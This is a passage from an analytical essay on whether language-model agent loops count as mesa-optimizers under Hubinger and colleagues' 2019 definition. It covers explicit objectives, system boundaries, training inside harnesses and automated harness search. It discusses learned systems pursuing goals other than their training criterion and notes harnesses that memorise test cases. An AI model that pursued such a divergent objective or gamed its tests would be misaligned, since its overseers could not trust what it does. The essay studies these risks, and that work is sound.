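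Passing the change test doesn't show that a system searches, either. A thermostat follows its setting without comparing plans. *Searching for Goals* reports a less trivial case, a small agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in a toy open-ended world. The experimenters looked for information about goals inside the agent and tried to redirect it. They reported finding "goal-conditioned reflexes" that were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable reasoning over long horizons. A ReAct loop might be similar, with a change to the written goal changing the next action without any comparison of plans in between.

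### Labels and translations

Calling a file "goal" is no evidence that it contains the program's goal. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against this kind of reasoning in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he coined the phrase "wishful mnemonics" for it. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that researchers would name parts of a program UNDERSTAND, GOAL or BELIEVE without showing that those parts did what their names implied.

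The warning applies to agent loops, with one complication. Renaming the variable `goal` to `x7` throughout an ordinary program doesn't change how the program behaves. In an agent loop, the word "goal" may also appear in the prompt, where the model reads it. "Book the cheapest refundable train" could have a very different effect under the heading "Goal" than under "Notes from a previous customer", so the label can help the sentence work as a goal. An experimenter can test this by changing only the heading.

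Even a written goal that controls an agent's choices may affect the model in ways a human reader wouldn't expect. Researchers discovered in 2023 that certain odd strings made models of the GPT-3 family respond erratically, which showed that people can't always predict a prompt's effect by reading it. Newer models don't have those particular flaws, but harmful or unusual training data might produce less obvious ones. One person who doubts that agents are readable spent a few hours looking for an innocent-looking prompt that would make a simple loop behave badly. The search found none, but this is only weak evidence against the concern.

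A more contrived objection is that the code around the model could make the written tasks misleading. Suppose someone modifies BabyAGI to store the opposite of every task and reverse it again on retrieval. The list would then contain "do not write a poem" when the agent is going to write one, so anyone who read the list literally would think the agent planned the opposite of what it does.

Defenders of language agents accept the example but think it doesn't matter much. On their view, it is enough that the agent's architecture lets someone work out how the stored text translates into what the agent will try to do, even if the words don't have their usual English meaning. In the BabyAGI example, the translation is "reverse every task", and a programmer could find it by reading the code.

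This answer works well for the loop's code but is less complete for the model. People can inspect the code that stores and retrieves a task, but the step from the retrieved words to a score happens in the model's weights. They can test that step by changing or paraphrasing the goal, but this only shows how the scorer translates the goals they tried. The answer also needs to limit how complicated the translation can be. With a long enough codebook, any text can stand for any objective, so a shopping list could represent the objective of winning at chess. For a loop's goal text to count as an explicit representation, the translation should be short, and the same translation should work for new sentences. Ordinary English meaning meets both conditions for most everyday requests, which is why people can use these agents.

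### Do people meet the clause?

If the objective clause requires a clean, readable function, it may exclude human brains, the example that made the idea of mesa-optimization vivid. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimizer that selects for genetic fitness, and human brains to the mesa-optimizers it produced. People pursue their own aims, such as food and company, and may decide to have no children, which is very bad for genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues call this only an evocative analogy, but in drawing it they assume that the brain stores an objective function.

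In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett saw little reason to think that the human brain compares alternatives against an explicit objective. He thought that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most and relies mostly on quick rules of thumb. By "explicit" he meant that someone could easily extract the content. Nobody can do that with a brain, so humans are not mesa-optimizers under a strict reading of the definition.

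A commenter objected that the attackers of September 11 must have searched through possible plans for ones that served an explicit aim. Barnett conceded that some human planning qualifies. He said that if someone listed possible actions in a spreadsheet, wrote down the cost of each and chose the action with the lowest cost, that "would certainly count". His doubts were about ordinary behavior, such as walking around, looking for food or doing a job.

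An agent loop with a scorer is very close to the spreadsheet, because it has a list of plans, a column of scores and a rule for choosing among them. It therefore fits the strict reading better than the average person does, and it fits completely if the scorer is a program that computes bits per byte. A loop that uses a model as its scorer is more like a spreadsheet in which an expert fills in the costs by intuition. The table and the expert's brief are explicit, but some of the reasons behind the numbers are not. The goal text meets Barnett's standard of easy extraction, but the rest of S does not.

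Another commenter argued that the definition can matter even if a system optimizes explicitly only some of the time. Suppose there are three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. If the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol will stay inside with a probability of 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. Like Alice, Bob will look for a moment when all five fail together, but he will take longer to find it. Many agent loops are more like Bob than Alice. A coding agent may work for an hour without scoring anything, then briefly rank three finished solutions against the goal to decide which one the user gets.

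The definition of a mesa-optimizer could include humans if it did not require an explicit objective. A participant in the discussion distinguished three descriptions of an AI system that goes wrong in new circumstances. The most specific requires the system to contain an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. A broader description requires only that it make sense to treat the system as pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. The broadest covers any harmful generalization. The participant wanted researchers to worry about the middle description, and feared that the 2019 paper had drawn their attention to the narrowest.

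Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, largely agreed. Mikulik was happy to give up the claim that such systems are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues also left room for this in a footnote. They ultimately feared a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search was enough to expect a coherent objective, but admitted that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient.

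The looser reading covers much more than humans. It includes heat-seeking missiles and the ReAct loop, which reliably works toward a written goal without scoring anything. It can also include a small network described by Barnett that always heads for the nearest key, because keys were a good route to reward in training. The network follows a simple rule: move along the wall until a key is in sight, then go to it. It has no list of options and no stored objective, but assuming that it wants keys predicts what it will do. The looser reading excludes a bottle cap, because treating the cap as having a goal adds nothing to a physical description.

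On this reading, an observer would infer the objective from the loop's choices, and the written goal would be only one piece of evidence about it. If an agent kept booking trains with one railway company even when a rival's ticket was cheaper and equally refundable, the best description of its objective would include a preference for that company, although the written goal doesn't mention one.

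## Where the system begins and ends

The location clause requires the search and the objective to be within the system, but the definition gives no rule for finding the system's boundary. The boundary seems obvious for a bare neural network. An agent loop combines a network with ordinary code, text files, tools and a person who can rewrite the goal, so there are several places to draw the boundary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) writes the full arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that supplies the objective and the authority to act on it. It treats the four together as the unit of analysis, partly because changing the available commands can change the results while M stays the same.

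### Four boundaries

Consider the loop whose written goal is to book the cheapest refundable train arriving before noon. The narrowest boundary includes only the model's weights. The written goal is outside it, since the weights are the same whether the file asks for the cheapest train or the earliest. The comparison of trains is also outside it, because weights are stored numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. Training may have left other aims in the weights, but it did not put this goal there.

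A slightly wider boundary includes the running network, which is the weights plus the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. The goal is inside this boundary during a call, but the comparison between plans may not be. In the minimal loop, the scorer rates each plan in a separate call, without the other plans in the prompt. A line of code outside the network then picks the plan with the highest score, so each call contains the objective but not the search.

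By contrast, the code of a ReAct loop compares nothing, so any comparison happens inside the network, in the same call that contains the goal. Networks can run searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, an agent whose network does a tree search over predicted future states, although its designers built that search in. It is hard to tell whether a language model is doing anything similar on a given call.

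The next boundary encloses the loop and its files. The goal file, the scorer and the line of code that picks the winner are all inside it, so the minimal loop meets the location clause. The widest boundary adds the booking site and the traveler. There are then two versions of the objective, the one in the file and the traveler's own, which includes wishes the file leaves out. The traveler may also do some of the search, acting as the scorer if the loop shows them all four plans and asks for a choice.

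| Boundary | Where is the goal text? | Where does the comparison happen? | Does it meet the search, objective and location clauses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | outside | nowhere | no |
| Running network | in the activations, during a call | inside, if the network weighs options itself | only in that case |
| Loop with its files | in the file and the prompts | in the scorer and the code | yes, if the loop has a scorer |
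| Loop, tools and people | in the file, alongside the user's unwritten wishes | in the loop and sometimes in a person's head | yes, but so would a travel agent and a customer |

Counting the whole loop as the system makes it easier to meet the location clause, which requires the goal to be inside the system, but it also brings in parts that training did not produce. Training produced all of the weights, but the goal is in the rest of the loop, much of which a programmer wrote.

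### What "outside the network" means

It is natural to say that an agent loop keeps its goal outside the network. Following the goal text through one round of the minimal loop shows why this is only partly true:

1. Before the run, the goal is a string of characters in a file.
2. The program reads the file into its own memory and pastes the text into a prompt. The network has not yet done anything with it.
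3. The model's software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one.
4. The network's layers transform these lists in turn, and each position can draw on earlier ones. The resulting activations encode the goal along with the rest of the prompt.
5. The network computes its reply from the activations, one token at a time.
6. The program keeps the text of the reply. The next call has to get the goal from its own prompt.

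In symbols, with h for the activations and W for the weights:

```
h     = F(goal text, record; W)
reply = G(h; W)
```

Changing "cheapest" to "earliest" in the written goal changes the activations h but not the weights W. The goal is therefore outside the network if "the network" means only W, but not if it means W and h together. Hubinger and colleagues write that a mesa-optimizer's objective is "determined entirely by its internal workings". For a language model in a loop, this can be true only if the internal workings include activations, which depend on the goal someone typed.

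Experiments provide evidence that a network turns an instruction into an internal representation that can work without the text. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models short instructions such as "map a country to its capital city". They identified the 20 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) whose activity most helped the model answer correctly when the prompt contained no useful instruction. They averaged each head's output over prompts with a real instruction and summed the averages into a single vector. Then they gave the model a question with no instruction and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the network. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%.

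The vectors worked much better in models with post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. This suggests that training puts a readiness to follow instructions into the weights, and the prompt supplies the particular task. How the model encodes the task also depends on how the task is presented. When Davidson and colleagues used worked examples instead of instructions, they found mostly different attention heads, and only 4 to 7 of the top 20 overlapped in their main models. But these were one-step tasks, and a vector that makes a model name capitals is not obviously an objective that a model could use to rank plans.

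Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied something closer to an agent. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time, and trained probes (small classifiers) to read information from its activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The activations held more of the map and the longer plans before the model reasoned in writing, and were more focused on the next move afterwards.

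A probe can show that the network contains information, but not that the network uses it as its criterion, although the agent's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. The activations also contain whatever else the prompt mentions. When the grid included a key that opened nothing, 75% of the agent's mistaken moves were toward the key. During a call, the network therefore contains a representation of the whole prompt, including the goal.

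### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, but his notebook has the wrong address, so he walks to 51st Street. On their view, the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

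Two copies of the train loop with identical weights but different goal files are very like Otto and Twin Otto. One books plan A and the other plan C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also compares a harness's external storage to Otto's notebook. The comparison fits goals less closely than facts, since the notebook stores beliefs. But Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favorite meals might be a case of extended desire.

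They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically trusts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past.

"The Extended Mind" by Clark and Chalmers lists four conditions under which a notebook's contents count as its owner's beliefs: the owner consistently uses the notebook, can easily access what is in it, automatically endorses it, and consciously endorsed it in the past. The goal text in the minimal loop meets the first two, because the code puts it into every call to the proposer and the scorer. It usually meets the third, since post-trained models mostly act on their instructions without questioning them, though they can refuse. It doesn't meet the fourth, because the user wrote the goal and the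 model never accepted it beforehand. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the fourth was necessary.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn these features into an engineering test for whether a memory store is part of an agent. The store must be fast. One that responds in about 100 microseconds barely interrupts a reasoning step of about a second, while a store on a distant server takes about 110 milliseconds. The loop must also use the store. In one experiment, agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once per run, so Khan and Lipizzi do not count it as extended working memory. They do count a store that the code checks before every action. By this test, the goal text is a better candidate for part of the agent than notes that the model saves and may never reread.

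*The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that a model that "already knows" the answer and ignores its external store is a closed system. A model that books plan A no matter what the file contains would be closed in this sense, even if the code pasted the goal into every prompt.

The notebook argument supports a boundary around the loop and its files better than it supports the wider boundary. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people should not automatically trust a language model's output. A careful user therefore consults the model instead of treating it as part of their own mind, which is how Otto treats his notebook. A traveler who checks the ticket before paying is using the model in this careful way.

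### The objection from coupling

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the notebook argument rests on a fallacy. They mock it by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that being connected to a thing, however closely, does not make something part of it, just as the neurons that control a muscle are not part of the muscle. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose that a cognitive process must involve content that does not derive from social convention. The words in a notebook have no such content, because they mean what they do only by convention.

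This is a good objection to the claim that the network has grown to include its goal file, but a weaker one to the claim that the file is part of the loop. A motor neuron isn't part of a muscle, but both are parts of a body. Similarly, the file and the network are both parts of a program that someone assembled. The location clause also doesn't require the system to think. A hand-written chess program satisfies it by containing a scoring rule, even though the rule's meaning is as much a matter of convention as the meaning of a sentence.

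Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement of speed or closeness could prove that a store is part of a mind. They claim only that the store fills the same functional role as the context window, which researchers already call an agent's working memory.

Adams and Aizawa's own proposal might favor the running network over the file. They argue that a person's mental representation of a stop sign need not get its meaning by convention, even though the sign does. If something like this were true of a language model, the file would have only derived content, while the activations would have content of their own. But Adams and Aizawa were writing about brains, and whether activations have such content is also disputed.

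### Borrowed machinery

Mateusz Bagiński's *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) approaches the boundary through biology. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes organisms that can reproduce by themselves, such as bacteria, from "scaffolded reproducers", such as viruses, which need the reproductive machinery of something else. Bagiński similarly defines a scaffolded agent as an entity that achieves its goals only by relying on agentic machinery that is not its own.

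Bagiński thinks a person who relies on a hammer is different from a virus that relies on a cell. People have hands and a brain that let them find and use many kinds of tools for many goals, while a virus has to drift until it meets a suitable cell. He contrasts a scaffolded agent, which is closer to a goal that still needs machinery, with an "agent with a goal-shaped hole", which has the machinery but needs someone to tell it what to do.

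This analogy fits the parts of an agent loop surprisingly well. A language model trained to follow instructions needs a goal, and the goal file supplies one but has no means of pursuing it, so neither could book a train alone. Bagiński doubts that something incomplete in this way should be called an agent, and suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a less committal name. By the 2019 definition, though, a goal file isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. The analogy favors drawing the system's boundary around the whole loop, which includes both the model and the goal file.

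### Finding agents by intervention

A more formal approach is to change how the world works and see what adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy when its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse knows this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

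A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most policies trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy is frozen after training and only the training process would have adapted.

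To apply the test to the train loop, suppose the railway starts exchanging its vouchers for cash. Plan B now counts as refundable and costs only €29, so it beats plan A. The weights are frozen and don't adapt. But the running network can adapt if the prompt mentions the new policy, much as a person can after being told. The loop can adapt whenever its record contains the news, and if it has a tool for reading the railway's website, it can find the news itself. By this test, the loop is a better candidate for the system than the weights are, and there is a case for counting the tools as part of the system too.

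Kenton and colleagues also show that the number of agents in a diagram of a system depends on its level of detail. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which tries to predict their rewards accurately. A detailed diagram shows two agents with different objectives, a coarser one shows a single agent pursuing reward, and both are correct. A third diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Someone who looked only at the loop's scorer could make the same mistake, because the scorer only rates plans, while the loop uses the ratings to decide which ticket to buy.

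They accept that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the diagram leaves out the true objective, the method will label one of its causes as the objective instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on their work, makes the related criticism that the method can find an agent in one version of a model and none in another that is essentially the same, depending on whether the modeler included separate variables for how each part works. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness in place of a yes-or-no verdict.

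### A target without an optimizer

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without separating the optimizer from its surroundings. In Flint's definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system has to include both what does the optimizing and what gets optimized. A building site with workers, materials and a blueprint qualifies, because if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the workers rebuild it. A tree also qualifies, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

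Under this definition, the train loop is part of an optimizing system that includes the booking site and the ticket, so the definition favors the widest boundary. If the railway cancels the train, a loop that is still running can book another. Flint also asks whether a tiny physical change can give a system a new target. It can for a robot moving a vase, because changing a few memory registers makes the robot take the vase somewhere else. A one-word edit to the goal file also gives the loop a new target.

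This definition doesn't mention an internal objective, so it can't settle the location clause. Under it, a ReAct loop is an optimizer if it reliably recovers from setbacks, even if it never compares two plans. Flint would also resist asking which component is the optimizer, and warns that "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer. For example, a person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money.

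A reviewer of the essay objected that the definition leaves out learning, and so puts bacteria and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI. The reviewer thought that an agent must be able to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. An agent loop can do this to some extent, because the same program can handle a railway it has never used before.

### Is the choice of boundary only verbal?

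If anyone may draw the boundary anywhere, the question of whether an agent loop is an optimizer could seem to be only about words. Clark and Chalmers faced the same complaint about the mind, and replied that the choice affects how scientists investigate it. For an agent loop, the boundaries direct attention to different things when something changes:

| Boundary | Someone changes "cheapest" to "earliest" | Someone replaces the model |
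|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | nothing has changed | everything has changed |
| Running network | calls that receive the new text have a new goal | a new network reads the same text |
| Loop with its files | the same loop has a new objective | the loop keeps its goal text but may read it differently |
| Loop, tools and people | the effect lasts if the user wanted the change | the user may reword the goal to suit the new model |

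Someone who examined only the weights would have no reason to expect the loop to switch from plan A to plan C after the edit. The running network is enough to predict a single call, but predicting a whole run also requires the code, which determines when an edit takes effect. The minimal loop reads the file once at the start, so a later edit has no effect until the next run. A program that rereads the file each round would switch partway through.

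Over several weeks, the people matter too. If a colleague changes the word in the written goal by mistake, the traveler may notice the wrong ticket and change the word back. The loop on its own has acquired a new objective, but if the system includes the people, the edit is a disturbance that the system corrects.

The file alone isn't enough either. If someone replaces the model, the new one may interpret the same sentence differently, for example by counting the taxi fare, and a reader couldn't tell this from the file in advance.

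Part of the dispute is still verbal. People who draw the boundary in different places can agree on every physical fact about the loop and disagree only about which part to call the system. But what they want to predict limits where they can draw the boundary. To predict what the loop will book, for example, they need to include both the goal text and the model that reads it.

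## Whether the optimizer was learned or built by hand

The "learned" clause requires a base optimizer to have found the system, but a programmer wrote part of every agent loop. Whether a loop meets the clause therefore depends on how much of an optimizer must come from training.

### A strict and a loose reading

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) can be read either way on whether a mesa-optimizer must be learned. It describes the mesa-objective as "not specified directly by the programmer". A typed request for the cheapest refundable train ticket specifies an objective about as directly as possible, so it wouldn't qualify. The paper also calls TreeQN, a network with a built-in tree search, "an optimizer by design", and adds that an ordinary network might learn a similar algorithm by itself. That contrast suggests that built-in search is not quite what the paper means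 by mesa-optimization.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" later discusses building search into a model by hand as a safety measure. It says this may let people "directly specify or train the mesa-objective", and it calls the resulting system a mesa-optimizer. In this usage, a system can apparently have a mesa-objective even if people wrote its search and chose its objective.

Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of board games contains both views. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 paired hand-coded search with learned evaluations, as AlphaGo did, and they count that search as work done "on the level of the learned algorithm". But they also say that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, "producing a mesa-optimizer". This wording suggests that they don't consider the program with hand-coded search a mesa-optimizer.

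These passages support two readings of the learned clause:

- On the strict reading, training must have found the optimizing itself, meaning both the search procedure and the objective.
- On the loose reading, training must have selected the system for how well it performs, and the system must be an optimizer. People may have written the search, the objective or both.

The glossary favors the loose reading. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, and a learned algorithm as one of the algorithms the base optimizer searches through. Neither definition depends on who wrote which part. The paper's warning about unintended optimization favors the strict reading, because a programmer who writes a tree search does so deliberately.

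TreeQN shows how the readings come apart. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, tested it on Atari games and a box-pushing task. A standard network for such games turns the screen into an internal description of the situation and goes straight from there to an estimated value for each action. TreeQN puts a search in between. A learned function predicts the next state and the reward for every available action, and the network applies this function again to each predicted state, down to a fixed depth. Values then pass back up the tree, in the simplest version like this:

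```
last level:     Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ · V(z')
levels above:   Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ · max over a' of Q(z', a')
```

Here z describes a state, a is an action, z' is the predicted next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The designers wrote the tree and the rule for passing values up it. Gradient descent produced the functions that predict states, rewards (r) and longer-term values (V), adjusting them together to make the estimates at the top of the tree accurate. The basic version doesn't force r to match the game's real reward at each step, but Farquhar and colleagues found that adding a penalty for mismatches helped.

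TreeQN uses a hand-written search to pursue a learned objective, so it meets only the loose reading. The minimal loop also pairs a hand-written comparison with a learned scorer, but TreeQN's components were trained for their job inside the tree, whereas the loop's programmer may have used an existing model.

### Five kinds of agent loop

| Case | Who wrote the search? | Who wrote the objective? | What selected them? | Strict reading | Loose reading |
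|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written loop around a model never trained in one | a programmer | the user | the programmer's judgment | no | no |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning inside the loop | a programmer, and perhaps training | the user, though training affects how the model reads it | training, by the results of the whole loop | only if the network learned its own search and objective | yes, if the loop searches |
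| Loop found by automated search | a language model, often starting from human code | people, or the language model | an outer search, by test scores | only if the outer search found both | yes, if the loop searches |
| Agent that writes its own subgoals | a programmer or the network | the user wrote the goal and the model wrote the subgoals | nothing, unless developers train the model in the loop | no | only with such training |
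| System that revises its own objectives | people | a language model, under a human research goal | a voting rule for the objectives, nothing for the whole system | no | no |

A hand-written loop around a model that was not trained for that use is not a mesa-optimizer even on the loose reading, because the loop was never evaluated during training. The model was evaluated on other tasks, such as predicting text or answering questions. The network itself could still be a mesa-optimizer.

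The main differences among the other cases come from what the selection process varies and what it scores. Let θ be the model's weights, H the code around the model, and R a score for the results:

```
separate training:          θ* = argmax over θ of  E[ R(θ) ]       (a person adds H later)
training inside the loop:   θ* = argmax over θ of  E[ R(θ, H) ]    (H stays fixed)
search over loops:          H* = argmax over H of  E[ R(θ, H) ]    (θ stays fixed)
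```

When the model is trained separately, H is not part of the training. Training inside the loop scores the weights and the code together and changes the weights. Searching over loops also scores them together, but changes the code instead.

### Training inside the loop

Reinforcement learning inside the loop matters most of these cases, because it selects weights for how well the whole loop performs. Suppose the train-booking loop has a flawed scorer that picks plan B, the ticket refundable only as a voucher, whenever B is on the list. Otherwise it picks A, the right ticket. If the proposer includes B in half of its lists, the loop succeeds half the time. A developer then trains the proposer with a reward of 1 each time the loop books the right ticket. Lists without B earn more reward, so the proposer learns to leave B out. Once B appears in only one list in ten, the loop succeeds 90%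 of the time. The scorer hasn't changed, but the proposer's weights now compensate for the flaw in this particular loop.

One objection is that training changes only the weights. If engineers train a network to drive a car, its weights may come to suit that car's brakes, but we wouldn't say that training found the car. By the same reasoning, the code around a language model is part of its environment, and only the network is a learned algorithm. But unlike a car, which doesn't help decide where to go, the loop's scorer and comparison help decide which ticket to buy. That makes the loop more like the chess programs, whose hand-coded search Hubinger and colleagues place at the level of the learned algorithm. The objection is much stronger for a loop whose code only carries out the model's commands.

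Developers often use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six fail and earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

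Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* that the choice of which attempts to group for comparison affects what the model learns about the loop. Suppose four attempts succeed in loop A and four attempts at the same task fail in loop B. Comparing attempts only within each loop gives all eight an advantage of zero. Comparing all eight together gives each attempt in A an advantage of +1 and each attempt in B an advantage of −1, so training encourages whatever the model did in A, including habits that suit only A's tools.

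They tested both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using recorded attempts from four coding harnesses. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, success rates rose by an estimated 0.48 percentage points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled groups, and even the larger gain was compatible with no improvement. Neither method produced a significant gain in a fifth harness that training had not used. But average success differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst of the four training harnesses. The harness also had much more effect than training on how the model divided its time between searching, editing and testing. For this model, the hand-written code mattered more than the changes that training made to the weights. But the model was weak, solving on average under 10% of tasks in each of the four harnesses, and it learned mostly from a fixed set of old attempts.

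Fresh attempts produced larger gains in Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, with a reward of 1 if its fix passed the tests. Ordinary GRPO in a simple fixed harness raised average success on three benchmarks from 31.1% to 35.3%. They then let a separate "teacher" model change the harness during training by adding tools and automatic reminders. The program kept a change only if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts usable for training, without lowering either. The harness changes, together with written advice that the model received only during training, brought the average to 44.9%.

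Removing the new tools and reminders afterwards, with the weights unchanged, lowered scores by up to 7.7 percentage points. Good tools might help any model, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the model and harness had adapted to each other. A more informative comparison used tools developed before training, with the same search procedure and tasks but for the untrained model. Those tools gave results 2.4 to 4.3 points lower on the three benchmarks. One reason may be that the model's behavior changed. Later in training it tested its fixes less often, so the teacher made the tool that prepares a fix run the related tests automatically. Tang and colleagues call the result of training a "model-harness pair", which fits the loose reading well.

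However, their base harness, like a ReAct loop, does not compare plans. Training inside such a loop meets the selection requirement of the learned clause, but any search has to happen inside the network, in the commands it writes, or over successive attempts. Developers could apply the same training to a loop with an explicit scorer, which would be the clearest case of an agent loop that is a mesa-optimizer on the loose reading.

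### How common this training is

By the second half of 2026, training in agent loops was an established method for coding models. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *LEGO-RL* that reinforcement learning for coding agents "increasingly relies on long-running agent harnesses", and they trained one model in three existing harnesses without changing how the harnesses run. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) calls the approach "harnessed agentic RL" and defines it as training in which the harness that users will eventually run controls the interaction, instead of a simplified loop inside the training software.

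Developers of large models report related methods. According to Le and colleagues, Kimi K3's training varied the harness configuration. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists "overfitting to a fixed harness" among the difficulties of reinforcement learning on long tasks, which can happen only when training uses a harness. The same project trained specialist models for general tool use and working in a terminal, so the method is not limited to repairing code.

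None of these papers estimates what share of models developers train this way, and most of the detailed evidence concerns coding. Still, it is becoming less accurate to describe current agents as loops around models with no such training. More typically, someone writes a new loop around a model that was trained in other, similar loops. Training selected the model for its performance in those loops, so whether the new loop counts as selected depends on how far the training carries over to it. Le and colleagues' result in their fifth harness is a reason not to assume that it does.

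### Loops found by automated search

A program can also leave the weights alone and search for better code to put around them. An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which researchers first described in 2023. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short hand-written "improver". Given a program and a utility function that scores programs, it asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

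```
new improver = old improver( meta-utility, old improver's code, language model )
```

The meta-utility is the average score, on a set of sample tasks, of the programs that an improver produces. After several rounds, GPT-4 had written improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and other strategies. One of them, developed on a single kind of task, also did better than the original improver on five new ones. On the logic puzzle 3-SAT, for example, it scored 75.1% and the original scored 21.2%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average results got worse from round to round.

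STOP's final loop is an optimizer that another optimizer found, so it meets the loose reading, but it fails the strict one because people supplied the utility function. However, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish mesa-optimization, where search arises because it helps with some other task, from meta-optimization, where optimizing is the task, and they set aside optimizers found by meta-optimization as a different subject. Zelikman and colleagues call STOP meta-optimization, and the term fits because STOP searches for a good improver.

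Later work makes the levels easier to distinguish. *metaTextGrad* (Xu, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a program that does a task, an optimizer that improves the program, and a meta-optimizer that improves the optimizer. Of the three, the program resembles a mesa-optimizer if it searches for good answers to its task. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) describes a progression from STOP to methods that search over agent designs written as code, and then to coding agents that read the scores and records of earlier versions and choose how to rewrite the harness.

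*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) describes a recent version of this outer search. The program starts from a benchmark's standard harness and keeps every working version in a tree. In each of 15 attempts, it picks one of the five best versions so far to build on, giving 65% weight to high scores and 35% to versions it has seldom developed. Under the second criterion alone, a version with no descendants is four times as likely to be picked as one with three. A coding agent then rewrites the chosen harness, and the program scores the new version on validation tasks. At the end, the program keeps the version with the best validation score and tests it on fresh tasks.

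The harnesses found this way averaged 69.5% across six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for Codex and 61.7% for Claude Code, all using the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison somewhat favors the automated search because it adapted a harness to each benchmark, while Codex and Claude Code were left unchanged.

Unlike STOP, this search looks for a harness good at shopping, fixing bugs or answering questions. If the coding agent adds a step that drafts several plans and compares them, it does so because comparing plans helps with the task, which is how Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to arise. If it also writes the criterion for the comparison, the loop could meet even the strict reading, because a base optimizer would have found both the search and the objective. Both would still be readable code and text. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar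 advantage of searching over code, which is that when a harness has only memorized its test cases, the signs tend to be visible in the code, for example as long lists of special rules.

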